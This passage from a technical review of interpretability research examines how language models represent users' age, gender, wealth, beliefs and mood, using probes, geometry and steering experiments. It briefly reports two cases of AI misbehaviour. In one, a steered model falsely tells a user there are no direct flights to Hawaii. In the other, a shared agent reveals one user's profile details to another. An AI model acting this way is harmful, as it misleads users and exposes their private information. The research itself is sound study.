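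The map is also too coarse to predict answers to particular questions, although it resembles the survey when averaged over hundreds of them. A linear probe on the layer 11 head's 128 numbers came 21–31% closer to the survey than the model's own answers did, but averaging the other groups' real answers to the same question came closer still. For age and party, this average had an error of 0.133, compared with 0.211 for a probe. Robbani used the head's probe to rank the groups on individual questions. These rankings had correlations between −0.05 and 0.07 with the true order, whereas a perfect method would reach at least 0.81.

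### When all activations point the same way

Distances between activations can mislead for several reasons. The most common is *anisotropy*, the uneven spread already seen in UniAR, where activations all point in a similar direction. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) measures anisotropy as the average cosine between randomly chosen tokens and traces it to a few "rogue" dimensions that dominate the calculation. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the average activations of different tokens also form a compact cloud far from the origin. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), their typical distance from the cloud's centre at the last layer is 0.3 times the centre's distance from the origin.

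In the example of three groups, adding (10, 0) to each of the original activations gives (11, 0), (10.8, 0.6) and (10, 1). The straight-line distances between the groups stay the same, but every cosine is now above 0.99. By cosine distance, the older Democrats are now closer to the older Republicans than to the younger Democrats. This change in order lowers the correlation with the survey from 1 to 0.5. Subtracting the average of the three activations from each one restores the correct order.

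Subtracting the average doesn't always help. At layer 17 of Mistral-7B's residual stream, Robbani found a median cosine distance of only 0.10 between cells. Subtracting the average raised the correlation with the survey from 0.185 to 0.301 with all 169 cells pooled. But it lowered the correlation within each of the three combinations tested, for example from 0.455 to 0.375 for age and party.

Both sets of numbers are correct. The pooled correlation also depends on whether cells in one combination are generally further apart than cells in another. Subtracting the average brought those differences in scale closer to the survey's but didn't improve the arrangement within any combination. Pooling can also hide a good match within a combination. Before any subtraction, the pooled correlation was about 0.17, although age with party and education with income each reached about 0.5. Robbani therefore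 compares only cells that combine the same two attributes.

### Which directions count as perpendicular

A cosine also depends on the *inner product*, the rule for multiplying two vectors to get lengths and angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training gives no reason to prefer the ordinary dot product over other inner products.

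Their argument concerns the last step of the model, which scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the final activation λ with that token's output vector γ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse of A's transpose doesn't change the model's predictions, just as changing the coordinates of the residual stream doesn't, but it can change the angles between output vectors. For example, if A leaves (1, 0) alone and turns (0, 1) into (1, 1), two perpendicular directions end up with a cosine of 0.71. Training depends only on the predictions, so it can't determine which angle is right.

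Park and colleagues propose choosing the inner product by meaning. A word's language and its gender can vary independently, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show, so the directions for English–French and male–female should be perpendicular. They call an inner product with this property *causal*. If such attributes are also unrelated across words drawn at random from the vocabulary, one can compute it as

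⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the output vectors. Like the Σ⁻¹ in the adjusted probe direction, the inverse shrinks directions in which the vectors vary a lot. The principle doesn't determine a unique answer, however. It leaves as many free choices as there are dimensions, and Park and colleagues took the simplest option.

*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* objects that the reported perpendicular directions appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, and dividing out the covariance can produce more right angles. Perpendicular directions are therefore weak evidence that the model has learned to separate two concepts.

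The causal inner product may also be a poor choice for some questions about people. Gender and occupation can vary independently, so this inner product would ideally make their directions perpendicular. But someone studying stereotypes wants to measure how much the two directions overlap in the model, and an inner product designed to remove that overlap could hide it.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) shows that the same problem affects an attention head's query and key vectors, which set how much weight the head gives each token, so the model's behaviour doesn't determine their cosines either. Similarly, one can stretch each head's 128 output numbers in Robbani's map without changing the model's behaviour, by undoing the stretch in the weights that multiply them.

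This doesn't make the match with the survey an accident, because the shuffling test works for any fixed way of measuring distance. But a different inner product could give a higher or lower correlation for the same head. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained model is a fact about that model. They argue that researchers who want to claim more should show that the geometry is stable across training runs.

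Even with a fixed inner product, similar distances don't guarantee similar computations. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that when small networks were trained to output two features of different difficulty, one feature could dominate the distances even though the networks computed both. In a model of people, party might dominate the distances even if age affects the answers just as much. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) shows that in simple linear networks, representational similarity reliably reflects what the networks compute only under constraints that allow only one set of similarities.

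### Two-dimensional plots

Papers often show groups as coloured clusters on a flat plot. The simplest method, principal component analysis (PCA), plots the points along the two directions in which they vary most, which can leave out a lot of the variation. After Robbani subtracted the average, the first two directions accounted for 51% of the variation between cells, so a flat plot would omit almost half. A few very long vectors can also dominate the plot, so ICLR Blogposts' *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* often leaves out the first token of each text.

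Two other popular methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep each point's neighbours close and may distort everything else. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that data with almost no separation can produce exactly the same t-SNE plot as strongly clustered data. t-SNE converts the distances d from each point into shares. A neighbour's share is exp(−d²/2σ²) divided by the sum of the same expression over all other points, where σ sets the size of the neighbourhood. Adding a constant to every squared distance leaves the shares unchanged, because it multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by the same factor.

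For example, suppose points in the same cluster are 1 apart and points in different clusters are 2 apart, so the squared distances are 1 and 4. Adding 1,000 to each squared distance gives 1,001 and 1,004. Points in different clusters are now only 0.15% further apart than points in the same cluster, but the possible plots are the same as before.

t-SNE can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues generated two high-dimensional clusters, which the plot showed clearly until they added a single point at the average of all the data. In high dimensions, such a point can be closer to every other point than those points are to each other, which disrupts the neighbourhoods that the method tries to preserve.

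Such errors matter when the points represent people. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) discusses a study of volunteers' genomes that drew criticism for a UMAP plot, coloured by self-reported race, whose seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact of the method. Repeated runs on the same data can also give different plots. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) repeats two standard warnings, against interpreting the distances between clusters on such plots and against running statistical tests on the flattened data. A plot can suggest a grouping, but researchers should check it against distances in the full space.

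### A curved space of personas

Even accurate straight-line distances may be the wrong ones to use if the activations lie on a curved surface. Similarly, the straight-line distance between two towns on opposite sides of a lake is a poor guide to the length of the journey by road. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) argue in *PersonaManifold* that this problem applies to *personas*, the characters a model plays when its instructions describe one.

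The researchers used about 2,000 persona descriptions, including 1,500 of professions, demographic groups and values and 500 of literary characters. They gave each description to three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, together with 40 questions about everyday situations. For each answer, they took the activation at the last token and subtracted the activation for the same question without a persona. The average of these 40 differences is the persona's point in the space.

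Near each persona, the points vary in only about 15 to 23 independent directions, depending on the model and the layer. Xu and colleagues connected each point to its nearest neighbours and measured distance along the shortest path through these connections. They counted steps as longer in directions where nearby personas rarely differ. This *geodesic* distance takes into account both the uneven spread of the points and the empty regions between them.

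The researchers measured curvature by comparing the distance between two personas with the average distance one persona's neighbours would have to move to match the positions of the other's. Curvature is positive, as on a sphere, when the neighbours' average is smaller than the distance between the personas, and negative, as on a saddle, when it is larger. Professions such as teacher and doctor tended to have positive curvature, while fictional characters tended to have negative curvature. These differences remained when the researchers compared only personas in equally crowded parts of the space, so crowding alone doesn't explain them.

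They also tested whether geodesic distance predicts behaviour. Each of 10,000 tests took one persona, another that behaved similarly and a third that behaved very differently, judged by their answers to 150 new questions. A distance passed the test if it placed the similar persona closer. Guessing would pass half of the tests. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

| Distance | What it takes into account | Tests passed |
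|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | straight lines only | 62.1% |
| Mahalanobis | uneven spread | 64.3% |
| Isomap | paths through the data | 65.8% |
| Geodesic | both | 68.2% |

The gain over Euclidean distance was 11.7 points for the quarter of pairs whose geodesic path deviated most from a straight line, and 1.4 points for the quarter that deviated least. We would expect this if the paths matter. But 68.2% is modest for tests that compare one of the most similar 5% of personas with one of the most different 20%.

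The evidence for curvature is weaker than the evidence that these paths are useful. In 20 dimensions, 2,000 points are very sparse, and the shortest path through sparse points zigzags even when the underlying space is flat. Comparing equally crowded regions doesn't remove this effect. A stronger control would be to run the same calculations on 2,000 random points from a flat cloud with the same spread. Xu and colleagues also show t-SNE plots with tight clusters of professions and scattered fictional characters, but t-SNE doesn't reliably preserve how tight or scattered groups are.

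They then steered the models from one persona to another along these paths, through intermediate points, instead of in a straight line. For strongly curved pairs in Llama, the similarity between a persona's replies rose from 0.58 to 0.72. They interpret this as greater coherence, though repetitive replies would also raise the score. The share of steps in which personality scores moved towards the target rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Three human raters judged how natural 100 dialogues seemed on a five-point scale. The average rose from 3.18 with straight lines to 3.91 with paths for strongly curved pairs, but only from 3.65 to 3.72 for nearly flat pairs.

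Much of the gain may come from staying near real personas, whether or not the space is curved. A simpler method that moved from one observed persona to the next, without smoothing the path, already reached a similarity score of 0.67 in Llama. In Mistral it scored 0.66, the same as the full method. However, its personality scores changed less steadily in both models.

### Regions instead of global directions

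Another approach drops the assumption that a concept has the same direction throughout the space. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide activation space into thousands of overlapping regions and describe an activation by its region and its position there:

x ≈ μₖ + Wₖz

Here μₖ is the centre of region k, the ten columns of Wₖ are directions in which activations in that region tend to vary, and z measures how far x lies along each. The method, called a mixture of factor analyzers, represents an activation near the border of several regions as a weighted mixture of their descriptions. It learns the regions from unlabelled text. Shafran and colleagues fitted versions with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions, each to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B or Gemma-2-2B.

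One region in Llama covers genres of fiction. Moving an activation towards the region's centre makes words such as "thriller" and "sitcom" more likely. Directions within the region distinguish fantasy from television series and spy stories. Broader concepts span several neighbouring regions. Emotion, for instance, has separate regions for happiness, surprise and other feelings. In a sample of 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours.

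To test whether these parts affect the model's output, the researchers changed the representation of a city's continent, country or language. For continent in Gemma, their method scored 85.7%, compared with 71.7% for *sparse autoencoders*, which describe an activation as a sum of a few directions from one large global dictionary. A method trained specifically to find the relevant directions scored 84.2%. The centres alone were enough to change these geographical facts, but using only the centres reduced the score from 80% to 39% when the task was to change which option the model picked in a multiple-choice question. This suggests that the position within a region also carries information the model uses.

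Steering Gemma by moving activations towards a region's centre got roughly twice the median score of steering with sparse autoencoders. Putting the concept in the prompt worked better than either method.

Nobody has yet used these regions to study user attributes, but they might help researchers account for the influence of topic on probes. If one region contains conversations about recipes and another contains job applications, differences between users might appear as different positions within each region. The direction from younger to older users could then differ between the two regions, and a single global age probe would mix the two directions. Researchers could test this by fitting an age probe in each region and checking whether it works in the others.

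### From described people to actual users

The studies of distance and shape do not show how a model arranges its users. Robbani named each group in the prompt, while Xu and colleagues assigned the models personas and took activations at the end of the models' own answers. A user who asks about a spreadsheet neither names a group nor assigns a persona, so the model has to infer any of the user's attributes from cues. Those attributes may make up a much smaller part of the activation than a persona the model was told to express.

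To extend Robbani's method to users, researchers would need conversations with people who have also answered a survey. They could have everyone end with the same request, average each group's activations at the end of that request, and compare the distances between groups with those in the survey. They would also have to control for wording and topic, as with probes. If the groups were still arranged as they are in the survey, that would be much stronger evidence of a structured user model than finding the same arrangement in prompts that state the groups.

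Age is a good attribute for a separate test of curvature. Researchers could average the model's activations for users of each age from 18 to 80, holding the topic constant, and check whether the averages form a straight line or a curve. They could then shift the activations in a conversation from one age to another, once along a straight line and once along the curve, and compare the replies. If the curved route gave more natural replies at the ages in between, and the same test on a flat random cloud of points showed no such advantage, that would be evidence that the curve is part of the user model.

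## Whether the representation is about the user or about someone mentioned

"I am rich, my neighbour is poor" and "I am poor, my neighbour is rich" contain the same words. A probe for the user's wealth has to score the first sentence high and the second low, so the activations must record who is rich as well as the concept of wealth. Researchers call the task of linking each attribute to the right person the *binding problem*. It arises whenever users mention their children, partners or clients.

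### The same words about two people

Suppose a user writes either "I'm rich and my neighbour is poor" or "I'm poor and my neighbour is rich." If "rich" adds (1, 0) to an activation and "poor" adds (−1, 0), whoever they describe, both sentences add up to (0, 0) and no probe can distinguish them. But if the user's wealth changes the first coordinate and the neighbour's changes the second, the sentences give (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and a probe along (1, 0) scores them 1 and −1.

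A classifier that counts single words would perform at chance on a balanced set of such sentences, but one that counts pairs of words would do better, because "am rich" appears only when the user is rich. Swapping the attributes therefore rules out only single-word shortcuts, unless the phrasing and the order of the two people also vary.

A model may not need separate coordinates for each person. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that models give each person and the matching attribute a shared abstract label, or *binding ID*. In the first sentence, the activations at "I" and "rich" would both carry label 0, and those at "neighbour" and "poor" would carry label 1. To answer a question about the user's wealth, the model would retrieve the attribute with the same label as "I". If models work this way, the activations at the last token need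 not represent "the user is rich" until someone asks about the user's wealth.

### A probe with several slots

A single token might also hold facts about two people. Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Slot Machines*, using Qwen3-32B and 10,000 prompts in which a user describes eight fictional characters one after another. Each description has four sentences and implies one of 15 traits, such as calm or honest. They took the activation at the end of each sentence, at layer 45 of 64, and trained a probe to predict the traits of all the characters described so far.

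An ordinary linear probe has one direction for "calm" and uses it at every token. Their *multi-slot probe* has several sets of directions, called slots, and a router for each character that decides how much each slot counts at a given token. For character c, the predicted probabilities are

p_c = softmax(Σₖ α_c,ₖ zₖ)

Here zₖ is the list of scores that slot k gives the 15 traits. Each score is a dot product with the activation, with nothing added. The weights α_c,ₖ come from the router for character c and add up to 1. The softmax function turns the combined scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

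Suppose that George is calm, Mark is honest, and the probe reads a token in Mark's description, just after George's. With only two slots and two traits, the scores might be:

| | Calm | Honest |
|---|---|---|
| Slot 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Slot 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Combined for George (weights 0.1 and 0.9) | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| Combined for Mark (weights 0.9 and 0.1) | 0.4 | 3.6 |

The probe gives a probability of 0.96 that George is calm and the same probability that Mark is honest, although both predictions come from one activation.

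The training did not specify what each of the probe's slots should represent. One slot learned to read the character being described, and another learned to read the previous character. Accuracy over all characters and tokens was 29.7% with one slot, 47.0% with two and 56.3% with four, compared with 6.7% for guessing. These averages are low because most characters became hard to read once two or more others had followed. The first character was an exception and stayed readable deep into the list.

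The weights of the current and previous slots had a correlation of only 0.11, which is more than chance would usually produce but means they share only about 1% of their variation. The similarities between traits in one slot had a correlation of 0.34 with those in the other, so one set of directions is not simply a rotated copy of the other.

This matters for a probe trained on sentences like "I'm poor, my neighbor is rich", which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti used. The user is the previous person at the end of that sentence, but the current person at the end of "My neighbor is rich, I'm poor". If other models resemble Qwen3-32B, a probe trained on only one order could fail on the other.

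Being able to read the previous person's trait also doesn't mean the model uses it. Bogdan and Lindsey asked the model for the name of the tall character and replaced activations with those from a prompt where someone else was tall. The answer changed when they did this at the tall character's own tokens but not at the next character's tokens, even though a probe can read the trait there too. The model did use these later copies of the trait to work out who came after whom and whether neighbouring characters had opposite traits.

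Qwen3-32B also scored barely above chance on sentences that link one word to two people, such as "food" in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro usually succeeded, so newer models may handle binding differently.

### No reserved place for the user

Bogdan and Lindsey then had the user and the assistant take turns describing characters. They again found the current and previous slots, along with one for characters the same speaker had described earlier. That slot represented the assistant's earlier characters during the assistant's turns and the user's earlier characters during the user's turns. No slot was reserved for the user throughout the conversation. This resembles the Othello network's "my piece" and "your piece", whose meaning depends on whose turn it is.

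In another version, each speaker described themselves in one turn, such as "Me: I find myself drawn to jigsaw puzzles". The probe read these traits through the same slots as the traits of invented characters, with similar accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B and a larger Qwen model did not treat self-descriptions differently either.

The one difference between the speakers was that information from the user persisted longer. A character the user described remained easier to read in later turns than the characters the assistant described just before and after. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that training may have taught the model that a reply should depend more on the preceding user message than a user message does on the preceding reply. The effect was modest, and it concerned what the user said about a character, not the user's own attributes.

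*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar arrangement for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The Anthropic researchers generated dialogues in which the human and the assistant had different, randomly chosen emotions. The directions for the current speaker's emotion were very similar whether the human or the assistant was speaking, and they were nearly perpendicular to the directions for the other speaker's emotion. The pattern remained when "Person 1" and "Person 2" replaced the human and the assistant, so the model seems to distinguish the current speaker from the other speaker rather than the user from the assistant.

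Given these results, the phrase "user model" may mean only that the activations hold accurate information about the user, as they do about George or Mark, without a dedicated place for it. A probe that reads the end of the user's message might have found a direction for the age of whoever is speaking. One could test this by having the assistant play an elderly character and applying the probe to its turns. If the probe then output "older adult", its direction would not be specific to the user.

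The self-description test covered only users who stated their personality traits in a game about characters. Real users give cues in every message, often through how they write, and a model could represent what an emoji suggests about the writer differently from an explicit description. The test also didn't cover age, gender or income.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence for a more compact representation. They used one learned matrix to compress a model's activation at the end of a conversation into 128 numbers, and a second to add those numbers to the activations of an identical copy that had not seen the conversation. They trained both matrices so that the copy would answer multiple-choice questions about the user as the original model did. In Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the 128 numbers changed 78% of answers about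 the chosen attribute, while shifting the full activation by the same amount changed 21%.

So a small subspace can carry much of what the model needs to answer questions about its user. But the training questions were all about the user, so the subspace may not be reserved for the user. It might also carry facts about a neighbour if the questions asked about the neighbour. The shifts were also imprecise, changing an average of 37% of answers about other attributes.

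An intervention from *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) could help here. The prompt describes two entities, each paired with an attribute, and then asks about one of them. At the token naming that entity, the intervention subtracts the average activation for entities in the first pair and adds the average for entities in the second, to test whether the model gives the other entity's attribute. Researchers could compute these averages from prompts about fictional characters and apply them to a question about the rich user with a poor neighbour. If the answer changed from "rich" to "poor", the model would be looking up its user in the same way as any other person.

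Models can distinguish between people in their replies without reserving a separate place for each person in their internal representations. In *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026), a shared agent in a virtual environment had access to two users' profiles and rarely mixed up their identities. But access to both profiles also led it to mention details that had not come up in the conversation, so attributing a fact to the right person did not stop the agent from revealing it to the other user.

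### When the speaker changes

The user can change partway through a conversation, for example when a child hands the keyboard to a parent. The 2025 blog post *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* simulated such changes for Llama-3.2-3B. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote conversations with five user messages, the first two from one age group and the last three from another. It wrote four conversations for each of the 12 possible changes between four age groups, for a total of 48. The users announced the change in this set but not in a second set of 48.

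The author applied an age probe at layer 20 after each exchange and counted the turns until it predicted the new speaker's age group. When the change of speaker was announced, for example by a child saying that his mother was taking over the computer, the prediction changed almost at once. Without an announcement, it usually changed within about one turn, though the average ranged from zero to two turns depending on the new speaker's age group. When the new speaker was an adolescent, it changed immediately in every conversation.

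That last result may reflect a tendency to predict the middle of the age range when the evidence is mixed, rather than adolescents being especially easy to recognise. In one unannounced change from child to adult, the probe still predicted "adolescent" two messages after the adult had taken over. The count also stopped at the first correct prediction, even if the next one was wrong, and the experiment could not detect long delays because it included only three messages after each change.

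A more basic problem is that the topic changed along with the speaker. In one conversation, a child talks about a pirate teddy bear, then an adult takes over and asks for a memo about project deadlines. A probe that tracked only the latest topic would change its prediction just as quickly. The probe may be doing this, because the author trained it on conversations from Chen and colleagues' collection, where *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts age. A useful control would be a conversation in which a mother asks first about her son's teddy bear and then about her own memo. The age estimate should stay the same even though the topic changes.

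Updating can also fail. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that stereotyped inferences persisted after users stated a different identity. The two results are compatible because the earlier cues remain in the text and the model can attend to them at any point. A fixed probe may also give wrong readings in a long conversation if its direction changes meaning as the conversation proceeds, as Lampinen and colleagues saw with truthfulness.

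### What the user believes

Users also differ in what they believe, for example whether honey goes bad. A model has to keep such a belief separate from the truth, which is another form of the binding problem. *(How) do LLMs track user beliefs?* (2025) looked for these beliefs in a compressed version of Qwen3-8B. GPT-5-mini played users who thought a claim was true, thought it was false or were unsure. It had four conversations for each of these three stances on each of 121 claims, or 1,452 in all.

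The author trained probes to predict the user's belief and whether the claim was true, then tested them on claims not used in training. The author read the activations either after the user's first message or after three to six unrelated turns and a neutral question. The table compares the probes' accuracy with that of a classifier based on word frequencies.

| Reading point | Belief: probe | Belief: words | Truth: probe | Truth: words |
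|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first message | 93.1% | 86.4% | 80.2% | 58.8% |
| After the unrelated turns | 81.7% | 57.9% | 78.3% | 54.5% |

The probe's lead of almost 24 points after the unrelated turns is weaker evidence than it seems that the probe detects more than wording. The word classifier reached 86.4% on the first message, which is still part of the conversation, so the later turns may only have made the words that reveal the belief harder for a word counter to pick out.

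In the more informative test, the author blocked attention from the last token to the message that revealed the belief. Accuracy for the belief fell to 38–40%, close to the 33% expected from guessing, even after the author retrained the probes. Accuracy for the truth stayed above 80%. The last token could still attend to the later turns, so those turns apparently did not carry the belief forward in an easily readable form. The model seems to retrieve the belief from the original message when needed, much as the binding-ID account would predict. The author notes that this doesn't rule out a persistent representation.

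The author also tried to steer the model by adding the difference between "believes it is true" and "believes it is false", but this did not reliably change the tone or length of its answers. Directions computed separately for each claim had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.15. The author concluded that the model had no easily accessible subspace for the user's beliefs.

The low cosine is weak support for that conclusion. Each claim's direction comes from four conversations per belief, so it is very noisy. If each direction is a shared part plus noise that is independent across claims, a cosine of 0.15 means the shared part makes up 15% of its squared length. Averaging all 121 directions would keep the shared part and cut the noise from 85% of the original squared length to 0.7%, leaving an average that is almost entirely the shared part. The probe also worked on new claims, so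 the directions must share some structure.

The failed steering is more direct evidence, but tone and length are crude measures of whether a belief has changed. The author also couldn't get activation patching to work and suspected a bug. Such a subspace was hard to find in this study, but it used only one small model and simulated users, and larger models may differ.

### Mood and the tone of the conversation

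The binding problem is worse for mood, because a conversation can have an emotional tone that the user doesn't share. *What gives you away* reports that the mood probe only partly separated the user's emotion from the general tone. In a side experiment on binding, the probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status appeared to track the user, and only the mood probe did not. The data from this check are unpublished.

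Even the gender probe doesn't respond only to the user's gender, since mentioning a brother or husband can shift its reading towards male. The effect seems small, at least for spouses. "My husband and I" scores about 0.56 logits more male than "My wife and I", roughly a tenth of the difference between "dad of three" and "mum of three".

Sofroniew and colleagues give a clear example of an emotion reading that doesn't describe the user. In their prompt, a user reports feeling great after taking Tylenol and asks for more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the reading for "terrified" rose in the later layers while the model was still processing the user's message. The user is cheerful, so the reading reflects the danger of the situation.

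A probe for the user's mood may largely measure the tone of the coming reply if it is read at the colon after "Assistant", just before the reply begins. In all eight scenarios tested, including one where the user complained about a useless answer, the reading for "loving" was higher at that colon than in the user's message. Emotion readings at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with those in the reply, compared with 0.59 for readings at the end of the user's message.

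A model can also represent the emotions of someone other than the user. When a text described two people with different emotions and later referred back to one of them, the representation of that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. A user who mentions an anxious sister could therefore produce a reading of anxiety without being anxious.

To look for a lasting mood, Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe on dialogues where speakers expressed their emotion, hid it or talked about something unrelated. It picked the correct emotion out of 15 in 39% of cases when the topic was neutral and 71–83% in the other conditions, compared with 7% expected from guessing. But on ordinary documents its readings were very weak, and the passages with the highest scores had little emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. If Claude keeps track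 of a user's mood between mentions, it may do so by looking back at earlier text, as Qwen3-8B appears to do for beliefs.

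## Changing the representation to test whether the model uses it

A probe can read information that the model never uses. Suppose a user's gender changes only the second number of a three-number activation, and every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read the gender perfectly, yet changing the number wouldn't change the reply. Real models come close to this. Qwen3-32B carries a copy of one character's trait at the next character's tokens but doesn't use it when asked who has the trait. Robbani found that a model can contain a faithful map of survey groups without the map affecting its answers.

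Steering is a more direct test of whether a model uses what a probe can read, because it changes only the activations, not the text of the conversation.

### How a push works

Chen and colleagues steer with the formula

x̂ + N·v̂

where x̂ is the activation, v̂ is the probe's weight vector for the target group, such as "older adult", and N sets the strength. The model processes the request as usual up to a chosen layer. There, a few lines of code add N·v̂ to the activation, and the remaining layers work with the result. The same thing happens for each token of the reply. The researchers then compare this reply with one generated without the push, or with a push towards another group.

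The choice of layers is a compromise because later layers may overwrite a change made too early, while a change made too late leaves few layers to turn "older user" into different advice. Many studies push at several layers in a row, and these pushes accumulate because the residual stream is a running total. Ten pushes of length 1 add up to a length of 10 if they point the same way, and to about 3.2 if they are perpendicular to each other.

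The size of the push depends on both N and the length of v̂, so N means little by itself. Neplenbroek and colleagues used N = 1 for Llama, 2 for OLMo and 200 for Gemma, whose probe weights were about a hundred times smaller. They chose these values by looking at the quality of the replies. If N is too small, the replies don't change, and if it is too large, they become incoherent.

Adding a probe's direction v̂ to an activation x̂ always raises that probe's score, because ⟨x̂ + N·v̂, v̂⟩ = ⟨x̂, v̂⟩ + N‖v̂‖². The score rises whether or not the model uses the direction, so only the model's reply is evidence of whether it does.

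### The 2024 test

Chen and colleagues pushed Llama-2-Chat-13B at layers 20 to 29 with N = 8. For each of their four attributes they used 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, and GPT-4 judged pairs of replies to decide whether the push had worked. They tried both sets of probes:

| Probes | Accuracy at reading the attribute | Success at steering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading probes | 0.94–0.98 | 0.80–0.93 |
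| Control probes | 0.91–0.96 | 0.93–1.00 |

Steering succeeded on 24–28 of the 30 questions with the reading probes and on 28–30 with the control probes. Picking between two replies at random would succeed on about 15, so both sets of probes clearly changed the output.

In one example, a model asked about travel to Hawaii first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers lowered its representation of the user's socioeconomic status, it said there were no direct flights. The user would have received false information, not just a recommendation for the cheaper option, with no hint that the answer had to do with money.

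GPT-4's judgement shows that the replies differed recognisably, but not how much they differed or whether they got worse. A single stereotyped phrase might be enough for a reply to count as a success.

### Why the better reader is the worse lever

The reading probes were trained on the appended sentence, at the point where the model is about to name the user's group, so their directions may partly encode which word comes next. That word is irrelevant to a reply about flights. The control probes were trained at the point where the model starts its answer, and its state there is much closer to the state that steering changes.

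There is also a geometrical reason why a good probe can steer badly, and it applies to both sets. In the earlier toy example, a younger user who writes formally has the activation (4, 4, 1), an older one has (6, 4, 1), and the logistic probe's direction is (1, −1, −1). Here is what happens when we try to turn the younger user into the older one:

| Push | Result | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 4, 1) | −1 |
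| Twice the probe's direction | (6, 2, −1) | 5 |
| The difference between the group averages | (6, 4, 1) | 1 |

Pushing the activation along the probe's direction gets the first number right, but it also makes the writing less formal and changes the third number, which is 1 in every real conversation. Pushing it along the difference of means gives exactly the older user's activation. The probe still gives a higher score to the worse result from its own direction, because it learned to subtract formality when estimating age, and pushing along that direction subtracts formality from the activation itself.

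Readability still helps predict where steering will work. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) found that simple measures of how well a concept's examples separate in activation space correlate strongly with how well the concept can be steered. A concept whose groups of examples lie far apart may be easier to steer than one whose groups overlap, even if the direction that best reads each concept isn't the one that best steers it.

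### From the cue to the answer

In their 2025 workshop paper, Chen and colleagues used steering as part of a *causal mediation analysis*, which examines how a cause produces its effect through an intermediate step. Here the cause is a cue in the conversation, the intermediate step is the model's representation of the user, and the effect is the reply. They measured each link separately.

They tested the link from cue to representation by running synthetic conversations with different users through the models and reading the activations with linear probes. They also deleted individual words from users' messages and recorded how the probe's prediction changed. To test the link from representation to answer, they steered the models' replies to 120 requests. As already mentioned, steering had the same effect as stating the attribute in the text. When they gradually raised the representation of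 the user's socioeconomic status, the prices of the items the models suggested also changed in small steps. This is better evidence than a single changed reply, since an intervention that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to change prices so steadily.

The poster's heading calls the user model "causal in all tested LLMs", but the abstract by Chen and colleagues says only that the analysis "suggests" a causal role. The abstract is closer to what the evidence supports, because a cue might change the representation, and a strong intervention on the representation might change the answer, even if the cue normally affects the answer by another route.

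Suppose a model suggests hotels averaging $250 a night in response to a neutral request, but $150 when the user also mentions working double shifts. Researchers could run the neutral request with the user representation copied from the other conversation. If the average fell to $190, then $60 of the $100 difference would come through the representation, and the remaining $40 would depend on something else, perhaps a direct association between double shifts and cheap rooms. This calculation requires the representation that the cue actually produces, rather than a push of arbitrary strength.

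Bouchaud and Ramaciotti steered four other models at one layer each. They asked the models to guess whether the user's name was Luna or Max, whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria, and whether the user lived in the South Bronx or Manhattan. They collected 100 answers at each steering strength. As they steered more strongly along the race direction, the answers shifted from one country to the other, and steering the opposite way reversed the shift. They conclude that the models rely on these representations "at least for some tasks".

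However, the tasks are very close to the attributes. Asking where the user's parents come from is much like asking the model to guess the user's race, so the answer is almost a second reading of the same attribute. The direction might also make "Nigeria" more likely for anyone in the conversation. Asking about a neighbour's parents, with the same change to the activations, would show whether the effect is specific to the user. Their career-advice experiment used a more natural task, but in it they changed the sport in the saved memory, not the activations.

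### When stereotypes contradict what the user said

*Reading Between the Prompts* used steering to correct a model that had guessed wrong about its user. Neplenbroek and colleagues built 14,000 conversations from templates. In each one, the user gives an introduction that either states their group or reveals nothing, then makes six requests for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some requests mention neutral items such as bread, and others mention items the researchers had found to be associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people. In the most important conversations, the requests suggest a different group from the one the user stated, as when a user says he is a man and then talks about designing clothes.

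The researchers checked the models' estimates in four ways. They applied their probes and measured which group's name each model gave the highest probability after "I think the gender of this user is". They also asked direct questions, such as "What is my race?", and made indirect requests whose answers should depend on the user, such as a request for a story about attending a festival from the user's culture.

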